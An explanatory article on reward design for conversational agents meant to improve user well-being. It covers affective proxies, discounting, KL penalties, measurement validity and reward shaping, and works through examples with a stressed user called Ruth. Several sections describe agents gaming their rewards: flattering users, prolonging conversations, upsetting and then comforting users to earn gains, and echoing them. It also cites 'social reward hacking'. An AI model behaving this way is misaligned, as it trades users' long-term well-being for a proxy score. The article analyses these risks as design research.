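# Training conversational agents for user well-being, and the risk of optimising a proxy

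## Well-being, mood and what a conversational agent is rewarded for

A conversational agent is a computer program that talks with people in ordinary language. Most current agents run on a large language model, a network trained on text to predict what comes next, which developers then adjust so that its replies suit a purpose. One way to adjust it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, a scoring rule gives each reply or conversation a number, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can come from checking whether a sum is right or predicting which of two answers people would prefer. It can also come from estimating how the user feels, such as how stressed they sound or how positive their messages are.

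Such an estimate is an affective proxy, a measurable sign of feeling that stands in for well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for them over time. Developers use a proxy because a chat gives them no direct measurement of well-being.

### One conversation as a learning problem

Suppose a user, Ruth, writes to an agent that she is behind on two projects, is sleeping badly, and does not know how to tell her manager. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the standard reinforcement learning vocabulary for language models, which applies to her conversation as follows. The state is everything Ruth and the agent have written so far, and the action is the agent's next reply. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the state. The reward is the number the agent receives after replying. Ruth's answer then produces a new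 state, which the agent influences but does not control. An episode runs from her first message until she leaves.

Rewards that come later in an episode may count for less. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The policy's total is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The choice of γ can determine which agent scores higher. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth's stress is estimated on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reward is the fall in the estimate after each reply. A soothing agent tells her that she is doing her best and that work is not everything. The estimate drops at once from 8 to 5 and stays there, so the rewards are 3, 0 and 0. A more practical agent asks which deadline matters most and what she might say to her manager. The estimate drops to 7, stays there, then drops to 4 once she has a draft email, so the rewards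 are 1, 0 and 3. With γ at 1, the practical agent scores 4 and the soothing agent scores 3. With γ at 0.5, the practical agent's last reward shrinks to 0.75, so it scores 1.75, while the soothing agent still scores 3. The two agents tie when γ is about 0.82.

Real dialogues differ in much the same way. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) included sample conversations between trained agents and people stressed by work. One agent offered sympathy turn after turn and ended by hoping the user would get through it. The paper's proposed agent brought up healthy ways to cope and asked what helped the user relax. The user replied that everything felt too overwhelming to relax, so the more useful question brought no immediate relief.

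Much of the usual training for chat models leaves out later turns. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, an episode is one prompt and one reply, there is no discounting, and the reply does not affect the next prompt. Such training would give the soothing reply 3 points and the practical question 1, and the episode would end before Ruth's email. Developers can instead model a conversation over many turns, but this makes the learning problem harder.

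### The usual training objective

Whatever the reward, developers seldom maximise it alone. The usual objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a reply that the policy π gives to it, and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply. E is the average over conversations and replies. The starting policy, π₀, is normally a model that already converses competently. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved π away from π₀. It is the logarithm of the probability that π gives a reply, minus the logarithm of the probability that π₀ gives it, averaged over replies that π produces. The result is zero when the policies are identical, and large when π often gives replies that π₀ would almost never give. The developer sets β, a number of zero or more, which determines how much the reward must increase to justify a given amount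 of drift from π₀.

The objective has an exact solution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy reweights the starting policy's replies by their reward, giving each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model would answer Ruth with a practical question nine times in ten and with effusive reassurance one time in ten, and that reassurance scores one point more. The best policy then reassures her 23% of the time at β = 1, 86% at β = 0.25, and 100% with no penalty.

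Korbak and colleagues call that last case distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always puts all probability on the top-scoring text, even where a varied set of good replies would be better. In earlier experiments on translation, summarisation and dialogue, the collapse showed up as less fluent and less varied text.

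Researchers have since disagreed about the penalty. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used it in 2026, while *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent projects that got better performance with β at zero. That paper is about rewards for solving tasks, and it would be rash to apply its finding to a stress estimate, which is a guess about a person and can be wrong in ways that training will exploit. The penalty therefore seems worth keeping for an affective reward. But it keeps the policy close to the starting model without measuring Ruth's well-being, so if that model already flattered its users, the penalty preserves the flattery.

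### Words, mood and life

The reward has to come from something a computer can record, such as the user's words, tone of voice or ratings. These signals are related to how the user feels during the conversation and to how their life goes over the following year, but any of the three can change without the others.

A small trial shows the gap between words and mood clearly because it scored both from 0 to 10. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to 30 days with a static website, a general-purpose chatbot, or a chatbot based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling strong emotion. Forty-two finished. A language model scored the sentiment of each student's first and last message in a session. Sentiment rose by an average of 4.28 points with the therapy-based chatbot and 1.59 with the general one, a difference unlikely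 to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Students also picked an emoji for their mood before and after practice. Mood rose by only 0.61 and 0.14 points respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and the median change was zero in every group. Questionnaires on mindfulness and emotion regulation showed no difference between the groups after 30 days.

Human raters read a sample of 34 sessions and agreed with the sentiment scorer on the direction of change in 82% of them, so the students' words did become more positive. One plausible reason is that people open a session by describing a difficulty and close it by answering an exercise. The two chatbot groups had only 13 and 14 people, so the trial cannot rule out a modest effect on mood, and the averages did move in that direction. Still, a developer who had used text sentiment as the reward would have seen a gain about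 seven times as large as the one the students reported.

Mood can also change without showing in what a person writes. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) reports an experiment that induced a happy, sad or neutral state in participants, who then wrote texts of about 120 words. Six automatic measures of sentiment all separated the happy writers from the sad ones, but none found a notable difference between the happy and neutral writers. If the same holds in a chat, a text-based reward will detect a user's change from sad to happy much better than a change from neutral to happy.

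Text sentiment tracks mood better over large groups. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2021) compared users' posts on an Austrian newspaper's website with 268,128 mood reports from a survey there over 20 days. The daily average sentiment of the posts followed both the level of reported mood and its day-to-day changes. But averaging over thousands of people cancels out individual quirks of expression, whereas a reward must be accurate for one person in one conversation. The result also comes from a setting where no system was being trained to raise the sentiment of the text.

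There are also more familiar cases in which a person's mood doesn't match how well their life is going. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for an optional chatbot mode with long-term well-being as its goal, give the examples of a woman in labour and an athlete at the gym, whose pain is part of something they value. They also mention smoking, and scrolling through social media over snacks, as cases where people can feel good without their lives going better. They add that people get used to improvements, so a lift in feeling may not last. An agent that agrees with Ruth that her manager is impossible may send her to bed calmer, but her conversation with him may then wait another week. An agent that helps her rehearse that conversation may make her evening worse. Her life can even improve with no change in her words or mood, for example if her manager decided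 that afternoon to hire a second person and she has not yet been told.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a conflict between a person's present and future selves, and asks how a system should weigh one against the other. The paper uses the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI system uses social cues to earn short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. Setting the discount factor γ to 1 does not resolve this conflict, because the sum of rewards still stops when Ruth closes the app.

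### What counts as a life going well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines its subject as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's 1984 scheme, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes and criticises. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theories hold that it is the one that best fulfils their desires over its whole course. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people, whether or not they want them. Psychologists more often contrast hedonic with eudaimonic well-being. The second term comes from Aristotle, for whom, according to *Eudaimonia in the contemporary science of subjective well-being*, eudaimonia was "activity expressing virtue".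 In *Living well*, the psychologists Richard Ryan, Veronika Huta and Edward Deci write that the hedonic approach focuses on an outcome, pleasure or happiness, while the eudaimonic approach focuses on a way of living, which includes acting from one's own choice and pursuing growth, relationships, community and health for their own sake.

An affective proxy is closest to the hedonic account of well-being, but a hedonist cares about happiness over a lifetime, and the proxy covers only the last few messages. On a desire-based account, Ruth's well-being would depend on whether she gets the working life she wants. On a eudaimonic account, it would matter whether she dealt with her manager herself or had the agent write every word.

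Researchers who want to know about more than the moment use questionnaires. Four come up often.

| Questionnaire | What the person rates | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with five general statements about their life | Life as a whole | One score for overall satisfaction |
| PERMA Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | Mostly life in general | A separate score for each area |
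| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | How often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them | Last two weeks | Severity from 0 to 27 |
| Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) | How often seven symptoms of anxiety have bothered them | Last two weeks | Severity from 0 to 21 |

The four scales measure different things. The PHQ and GAD scales measure symptoms, and clinicians and researchers use them for screening. Ye and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who scored above 14 on the PHQ-9 or reported any suicidal thoughts. A person with no symptoms can still think their life is going badly, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale records that kind of judgement. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that defining well-being as life satisfaction amounts to holding a desire theory, one about what people want for their lives overall. The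 PERMA Profiler is the closest to a eudaimonic account, because it covers meaning and relationships as well as pleasant feeling.

None of these measures can supply a reward after every reply. A score that covers two weeks may come after hundreds of messages, and it does not show which of them helped. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem: the longer the wait for an outcome, the sparser and noisier the feedback, and the more strongly training favours whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect.

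### From engagement to affect

For commercial chatbots, that signal was at first engagement, meaning how much people use the product. The clearest early account comes from Chai Research, a company whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it dull. The company then trained a smaller model on real chats to predict whether the user would keep talking after a given reply and whether the user would press the button for a different one. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and sent the one that the smaller model scored highest. The prediction served as a reward, but this was not full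 reinforcement learning because the chatbot's own parameters stayed fixed.

The method raised engagement, which was its aim. Average conversation length grew by up to 70%. In a 30-day test on new users, the version that predicted both whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would ask for a different reply raised the share of people still using the app on day 30 by 30%, relative to a chatbot with no such selection. However, the prediction that lengthened chats more raised retention less. Choosing replies that would keep the conversation going lengthened chats by 24% and raised retention by 12%, while choosing replies that the user would not ask to replace lengthened chats by only 4% and raised retention by 25%.

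Irvine and colleagues wanted to build an entertaining product, and they assumed that captivated users talk for longer and come back. For a user like Ruth the assumption fails, because a long conversation may mean that the agent is helping her or that she is still stuck at one in the morning. If the agent helps her well, she may not need it on day 30. Heavy use of companion apps was also a cause for concern at the time. Kirk and colleagues cite 2023 figures in which the average time spent with characters on Character AI was four times that spent with ChatGPT, and they quote a blogger who chatted for hours without a break and began to feel addicted.

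Affect seems the obvious alternative to engagement as a reward. A stress estimate is at least an attempt to measure how Ruth feels, and rewarding a fall in it does not treat an extra hour of conversation as a gain in itself. Like engagement data, and unlike questionnaires, the estimate is available after every message, so a developer can put it straight into the objective in place of r(x, y). Optimising it in this way exposes it to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The outcome then depends largely on how the developer turns a stress or sentiment estimate into a reward.

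## Turning stress and sentiment estimates into a reward

To reward an agent for lowering Ruth's stress, a developer needs an estimate of her stress after each message and a rule that converts those estimates into a reward. The estimate can come from her words, her voice, her face, a wrist sensor, or her answer to a question.

| Signal | Cost | Delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Almost nothing per message | Under a second | Sarcasm, unfamiliar dialect, distress about someone else |
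| Language-model judge | One extra model call per message | A few seconds | Mistaking politeness for contentment, missing indirect complaints |
| Voice | Microphone, and consent to recording | Seconds | Background noise, mistaking excitement for stress |
| Face | Camera, and consent to filming | Seconds | Polite smiles, hidden displeasure |
| Body sensors | A watch or wristband for each user | Seconds to minutes | Exercise, coffee, excitement |
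| Self-report | The user's time and patience | Whenever the user answers | Skipped questions, faulty memory, answers meant to please |

### How closely the estimates match what people feel

A text classifier is a small model that sorts writing into categories such as "stressed" and "not stressed". In tests on Reddit forum posts, the best classifier in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Interpreting Stress in Natural Language* (2022) matched the dataset's labels 82% of the time. A far simpler method that only records which words appear reached 80%, so most of the signal was in the vocabulary. The vocabulary a classifier learns depends on its training text. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) trained its classifier on text that included 2.3 million posts from discussions of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and someone stressed about late projects may write quite differently from the people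 in those discussions.

A classifier's output is also awkward to use as a reward, because it is the probability that a text belongs in the "stressed" category, not a degree of stress. *roberta-chatbot-stress*, a stress classifier for chatbots published by a developer called reecursion, has an accuracy of 83%. In its training log, accuracy barely changed over five passes through the data, while the loss on held-out text, which penalises confident mistakes, more than doubled. The classifier was probably assigning higher probabilities to its wrong answers. A reward built on such a model could jump from near 0 to near 1 after a small change of wording.

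A bigger problem with accuracy figures like these is that the labels usually come from people who read the text, not from the person who wrote it. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then gave the posts to other people and to five language models. On a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms, the language models scored 0.40. Human readers scored 0.32 if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 if they differed on at least two of these. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But they already beat the human readers on most emotions, which suggests that much of what the writers felt could not be read from the posts. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service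 chats, participants' own emotion labels also agreed only weakly with those of outside annotators, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some errors are predictable. If Ruth writes "Wonderful, a third deadline", a classifier that relies on vocabulary is likely to score the message as positive. If she signs off with "Thanks, that's really helpful" out of habit, a judge may record relief. Evidence on dialect and culture is thinner. Readers from the author's own demographic group scored higher, which suggests that background matters, but telling the language models about the author's background improved their labels only slightly. *From Affect to Values* compared text scores with a Chinese-language questionnaire about the past month and found correlations of 0.18 for positive feelings and 0.26 for negative ones. If a judge misreads one group of users more often than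 another, the agent will learn less about how to help that group.

In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026), people's words predicted their contentment better than the sound of their voices did. The researchers collected 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, along with each speaker's rating of how they felt at that moment. They trained models on some speakers and tested them on others. Predictions from the words alone had a correlation of 0.36 with reported contentment, compared with 0.15 for predictions from features such as pitch, loudness and rhythm. The researchers had asked people to talk about their situation, thoughts and feelings, which gave the words an advantage. Words would have a similar advantage in a chat about stress.

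A model's ratings can also match listeners' ratings without matching what the speaker feels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested emotion models on 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two sets of ratings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. An audio model trained on listeners' ratings scored 0.48 against other listeners' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers sounded, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. This matters for estimating stress, because stress partly involves being keyed up. Text models did better on how positive or negative the speakers felt, scoring about 0.3. Agreement rose to 0.8 where a language model rated the content as most important to the speaker, and fell to almost 0 where it rated the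 content as of little importance. Ruth's opening message about her manager would therefore be fairly easy to score and her closing pleasantries very hard, and a sentiment change is the difference between those two scores.

How well sentiment scores match people's feelings also depends on the length and setting of the conversation. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, scored transcripts with lists of positive and negative words. In monologues of about two minutes on emotional events, the scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 with the speakers' own ratings. In half-hour video calls between strangers, no correlation with self-report replicated across both samples. More positive words went with happier faces in the calls, but the faces tended not to track how people said they felt, as one would expect if people smile to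 be polite. Developers still use such signals. The robot coach VITA, for example, takes its reward from face and speech. One popular score in the study, which adds up the sentiment of individual words and then rescales the total, gave 99.2% of the long transcripts the highest possible value. An agent rewarded with that score could do well just by keeping people talking.

Body sensors don't rely on users' polite words, but they measure physical arousal, which has many causes. In *Integrating Physiological Data with Large Language Models for Empathic Human-AI Interaction*, Dongre, Behravan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on wrist measurements of pulse, sweat and skin temperature. On this laboratory dataset, it distinguished stress from calm or amusement with 85.1% accuracy. They then had eight doctoral students wear a smartwatch for a working day and discuss the day's stress reading with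 a chatbot. Some were surprised that the reading contradicted their own view. The model detected no stress in two students, yet one of them scored high on distress, worry and engagement in questionnaires both before and after work. Eight people are too few to estimate an error rate, but the laboratory result clearly doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on an ordinary day.

Asking Ruth is the most direct method, and researchers judge the other signals against it, but it is hard to ask often enough. For *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022) collected emotion ratings ten times a day for two weeks, which few people would tolerate from a chatbot. Munin and colleagues add that frequent ratings may dull people's answers, while a single rating at the end is biased towards the strongest and most recent moments. A sensible compromise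 is to ask occasionally and use the answers to train and check an automatic estimate. Koch and colleagues trained models on speakers' own ratings and reached a correlation of 0.35 for arousal, meaning how calm or excited a speaker is. Models trained on listeners' ratings could not recover arousal in the monologues. The recordings and measures differed, but the source of the labels probably explains part of the difference in results.

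Even the highest correlation that Koch and colleagues found, 0.37, means that the estimate accounts for only about 14% of the variation in what people report. Random error of that size is tolerable because it averages out over many conversations, but systematic error remains. If the estimate counts every thank-you as relief, training will favour replies that make people say thank you.

### One hundred employees and three automatic measures

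*User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) compares self-reports with automatic scores more directly than most studies do. Cognitive reappraisal means changing how one interprets a stressful situation to change its emotional effect. One hundred employees of a large US technology company each spent about 23 minutes with a chatbot that led them through eleven questions on a stressful situation at work. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was instructed not to offer advice or interpretations of its own.

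The employees rated their stress about the situation from 1 to 5 before and after the session, and the average fell from 3.38 to 3.09. The researchers also divided each conversation into thirds and scored the employees' messages with a sentiment classifier, a stress classifier and a language model that rated stress from 1 to 5. All three measures improved significantly between the first third and the last (p < 0.001 for each). The sentiment classifier and the language model showed a change by the middle third, but the stress classifier showed no significant change by then (p = 0.69).

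The self-reports and the automatic scores agreed on direction for the group as a whole, which is much weaker than the agreement about individuals that a reward needs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared group trends, and the same trends could appear even if the people whose language became more positive were not the people who felt better. The self-reports also changed less than the averages might suggest. The published test statistics imply that only about 43 of the 100 employees changed their stress rating, assuming the usual form of the test, which ignores unchanged answers.

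The order of the questions could also explain the more positive language. The early questions asked what was most troubling about the situation and how the person felt when thinking about it. The last ones asked how they could see the trigger as a challenge rather than a threat, and the difficulties as opportunities. An employee who answered as asked would have used gloomier words at the start and more hopeful ones at the end, even if their stress had not changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the automatic scores only as supporting evidence, which seems right. An agent rewarded on these scores would learn to ask users for positive interpretations just before the conversation ended.

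One participant reported no change in stress but said the session had helped them structure their approach to the problem. None of the three text measures covers that benefit.

### Paying for level, change or gains

Suppose the developer has settled on an estimate of Ruth's mood from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The simplest reward is the estimate itself, given after every reply. Six turns at a mood of 6 then total 36 points, while three turns at 8 total 24. The agent gets more reward by keeping Ruth moderately content for twice as long, so it is again rewarded for engagement, which this reward was meant to replace. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same effect in other reinforcement learning tasks, where bonuses at each step can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

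Subtracting a fixed amount per turn doesn't solve the problem. If the developer subtracts 7, the long conversation scores −6 and the short one scores 3, as intended. But when Ruth arrives with a mood of 3, each turn near that level lowers the agent's total reward by about 4 points, and the agent may maximise its reward by getting her to leave.

Rewarding change avoids both problems. The table below compares three ways for Ruth's mood to go from 5 to 6: at once, after a turn with no change, or after a dip to 2 while she faces something unpleasant.

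| Reward | 5, 6 | 5, 5, 6 | 5, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after every reply | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Signed change, no discount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gains only, no discount | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Signed change, discount factor 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With signed change and no discount, the rises and falls cancel, so the total reward is the final mood minus the starting mood. The dip doesn't reduce the total as long as Ruth recovers before she leaves. If she closes the app while her mood is at 2, the total is −3, so an agent that expects people to leave early will still avoid hard questions. The rule also covers only a single session. If Ruth arrives low and leaves higher every evening, the agent earns the same reward each time, even if nothing improves from month to month.

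A developer might reward only gains, so that the agent isn't penalised for raising a painful subject. The path through 2 then earns 4 points, against 1 for the direct rise, because the whole recovery counts and the fall doesn't. A second dip and recovery would bring the total to 8, so the agent earns the most by upsetting Ruth and then comforting her.

In a well-known precedent from reinforcement learning, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the start. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote their account.

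Discounting causes the opposite problem. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the path through 2 scores −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6, because the fall counts in full but the later recovery is discounted. This is 0.4 points less than the direct rise, with 0.1 lost to the delay and 0.3 to the dip. If γ is below 0.75, the path's total is negative, and an agent that leaves Ruth at 5 with small talk scores better than one that takes her through a difficult subject to 6. The developer who chooses γ therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how heavily to penalise useful discomfort.

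### Mood as a hint and mood as the goal

Sometimes a developer has a better target than mood, such as Ruth's answer when asked whether the conversation helped, but it doesn't arrive until the next day. Mood estimates can then serve as extra rewards during the conversation, a technique called reward shaping. But changing the reward may define a different task, as *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015) notes for spoken dialogue systems.

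Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint without this danger. The developer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. Each time the conversation moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives the following on top of its main reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F leaves the best policy for the main reward unchanged, even if Φ is a poor guide. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to do this, unless the developer knows more about the task.

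*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when episodes end, the potential must be zero in every final state. Let Φ be Ruth's estimated mood and γ be 0.9. On the path 5, 2, 6, the hints are 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 and then 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4. When the conversation ends, the potential drops to zero, which gives a last hint of −6. The discounted total is −3.2 + 0.9 × 3.4 − 0.81 × 6 = −5. On the direct path from 5 to 6, the hints are 0.4 and −6, and the total is again 0.4 − 0.9 × 6 = −5. Every path that starts at 5 totals −5 because the terms in between cancel. The hints can speed up learning by giving earlier feedback, but they give the agent no reason to prefer one way of ending the conversation to another.

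Suppose the developer leaves out the last hint, so that the agent keeps the reward for the mood Ruth leaves with. The path through 2 now totals −0.14, and it would total more if she finished at 9. The mood estimate, previously a hint about whether the conversation helped, has become a second goal that may conflict with the first, or the only goal if there is no main reward. The theorem therefore does not cover a reward for final sentiment. The usual training on single replies has the same effect if the agent is rewarded for the mood in Ruth's next message and the episode stops there, because nothing later subtracts that reward.

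The formula is still useful to a developer who does want final mood as the goal. Without the last hint, the paths 5, 5, 6 and 5, 2, 6 both earn −0.14, so the agent is penalised for the delay but not for the dip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a path that returns to its starting state has a net change in potential of zero, so the agent can't gain reward by circling as the bicycle did.

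### People who start at a low point

A reward for change can also credit the agent for improvement that would have happened anyway. People often turn to a support chatbot when they feel worse than usual, and they will probably feel better later whatever the agent does. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose Ruth's mood averages 6, and her moods an hour apart have a correlation of 0.5. If she opens the app at 3, her expected mood an hour later is 6 + 0.5 × (3 − 6) = 4.5, a gain of 1.5 points even without help. If she opens it at 8, her expected mood an hour later is 7, a drop of 1 point. Errors in the mood estimates add to the effect, since an unusually low estimate is often partly due to an error that won't recur in the next one.

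The reappraisal study had no comparison group, so some of its 0.29-point fall in stress may be recovery of this kind. The distortion can also affect training. If a developer ranks logged conversations by improvement and trains the agent on the best ones, many of those will simply have begun badly. Phrases that agents mostly use with very unhappy people, such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this", will then look more effective than they are.

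The remedy is to compare different replies to the same message. The change in Ruth's mood after a reply has three parts: the recovery she would have made anyway, the effect of that reply, and noise. The recovery is the same whichever reply she gets, so subtracting the average change across replies removes it. Suppose she is at 3, and four replies would take her to 4, 5, 5 and 6. The gains are 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the replies score −1, 0, 0 and +1. Even if 1.5 points of each gain were ordinary recovery, the scores would be the same. They would also be the same if the developer used her final mood instead of the change, because all four replies start from the same mood.

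The real Ruth receives only one reply, so a developer has to estimate her reactions to the other three. A simulated user or a model that predicts how people respond can provide these estimates, but the scores will then include that model's errors. Alternatively, the developer can randomly assign different replies to many people in similar situations and compare the averages. Ye and colleagues' trial of the therapy-based chatbot used this method to compare whole chatbots. Sentiment also rose with the general-purpose chatbot, so the therapy-based chatbot's advantage is only the difference between the two rises, 2.69 points.

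### Weighting several terms

Few developers would trust a single estimate, so they often add several together. For Ruth, the reward for a reply might be

r = w₁ · (fall in stress) + w₂ · (sentiment change) + w₃ · (fluency)

where fluency is a score for how well the reply reads, and each w is a weight. The weights mean little until the terms share a scale. If stress runs from 0 to 10 and fluency from 0 to 1, equal weights let stress decide nearly everything. Suppose one reply lowers stress by 1, raises sentiment by 0.2 and has a fluency of 0.9, while a garbled but gushing one scores 3, 0.6 and 0.3. With all weights at 1, the garbled reply wins by 3.9 to 2.1. Raising the fluency weight to 5 reverses the result, to 5.1 against 5.7. A cleaner solution is to reject any reply below a minimum fluency, so that no amount of apparent cheer can pay for bad writing.

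Adding a stress estimate to a sentiment estimate also protects against errors less than it seems to. Both usually come from the same words, so a grateful sign-off from a user who feels no better can raise estimated sentiment and lower estimated stress, and the reward counts the same error twice. A sensor reading or an occasional self-report would be a better second term because its errors have different causes.

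In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write a therapist's replies, using a reward with five terms. The weights were 1.1 for text quality, 1.2 for choosing a suitable emotion label, 1.1 for relevance to the user's message, and 0.7 each for empathy and positive sentiment. They chose these weights from preliminary experiments, without a systematic search. The sentiment term scored the agent's reply, not the user's, so it rewarded the agent for sounding positive whether or not the user felt better.

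Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the emotion labels to 99.34%, from about 92–95% after ordinary fine-tuning. A language-model judge rated the replies' practical helpfulness at 1.49 out of 5, compared with 1.48 before reinforcement learning. The model also sometimes parroted the user. When a user said that an ex kept texting and they didn't know how to respond, it asked, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suspect that they gave relevance too much weight. Their measure of relevance must also have contributed, because it scored how similar in meaning the reply was to the user's message, and an echo is about as similar as a reply can be. A lower weight would reduce the reward for echoing, but the measure would still count echoing as relevance.

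A developer cannot use the reward to check whether its weights are right, because the replies that best fit the weights will score highest whatever the weights are. The developer has to check them against a separate measure, such as users' ratings of conversations not used in training. Even with well-chosen weights, the reward can only rank the replies that the agent produces, so if all four drafts for Ruth are poor, training will reinforce the least bad of them.

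## Warm-starting the agent before reinforcement learning

The usual way to get better drafts is to warm-start the agent with a workable policy before reinforcement learning begins. The policy can come from recorded conversations, an existing model, a simulation or a set of rules. Without it, the agent would have to learn from scratch on people like Ruth.

An agent that learned from scratch would harm some users, because it has to send bad replies before it can learn to avoid them. A language model that has only learned to continue text might answer Ruth with another complaint about work, or with the kind of sneer people post on forums. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) warns that a reply meant to help can have the opposite effect, which could be deadly for someone at risk of self-harm.

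Useful feedback would also be rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is good and the agent drafts four replies to each message. All four drafts will be bad for 99.6% of messages, and if they all earn the same low reward, training has no basis for favouring any of them. If one reply in five is good, 59% of messages will get at least one good draft. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) shows the effect in mathematics. Three stages of reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 9.6% to only 12.0% without prior fine-tuning, but the same model reached 28.0% when it was fine-tuned first.

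### Imitating human supporters

The most direct warm start is supervised fine-tuning on support conversations. The model receives a conversation up to the supporter's reply, and training raises the probability the model gives to each word of that reply. The loss for a word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a word with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61.

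Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, added further terms to this loss. Their system, SUPPORTER, started from a small chat model called BlenderBot and a set of 1,053 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The warm-up loss was

L_warm = L_gen + L_emo + L_kws + L_mse

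L_gen is the word-by-word loss above. L_emo penalises wrong predictions of the user's emotion in the latest message and in the next one. L_kws does the same for the keywords of the reply and the user's next message. L_mse is a very small term that keeps the parts of the network making these predictions close to the model's general representation of the conversation. The warm start therefore trains the model to predict the user's reaction as well as to write a reply.

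In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy chose which of these predictions to draw on before writing. The reward was

r = 0.1 · (uplift) + 1.0 · (match) + 0.1 · (fit with the conversation) + 1.0 · (fit with the next message)

Uplift adds up how much more positive the reply is than each message the user has sent so far, with less weight on later messages. If a reply scores 0.5 above every user message, uplift is about 0.5 on the first turn and 2.2 by the fifth, so the incentive to be cheerful grows over the conversation. Like Zhang and Ive's sentiment term, uplift scores the agent's own words. Match is higher when the reply is about as positive as the user's next message, but that message comes from the recorded conversation, where the user was answering a human supporter and not SUPPORTER.

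On a test score identical to uplift, SUPPORTER reached 0.743. The warm start alone reached 0.629, and training without the warm start reached 0.673. Zhou and colleagues write that optimising for the reward without a warm start reduced dialogue quality, but their figures show little sign of this. Replies from that version scored 0.638 for fit with the conversation, compared with 0.644 for the warm start alone. One likely reason is that the imitation loss stayed in place during reinforcement learning, so even this version learned from human replies. A high uplift score is also easy to get. An older model that often produced stock lines such as "I am glad I could help you" scored 0.658, higher than the warm start alone.

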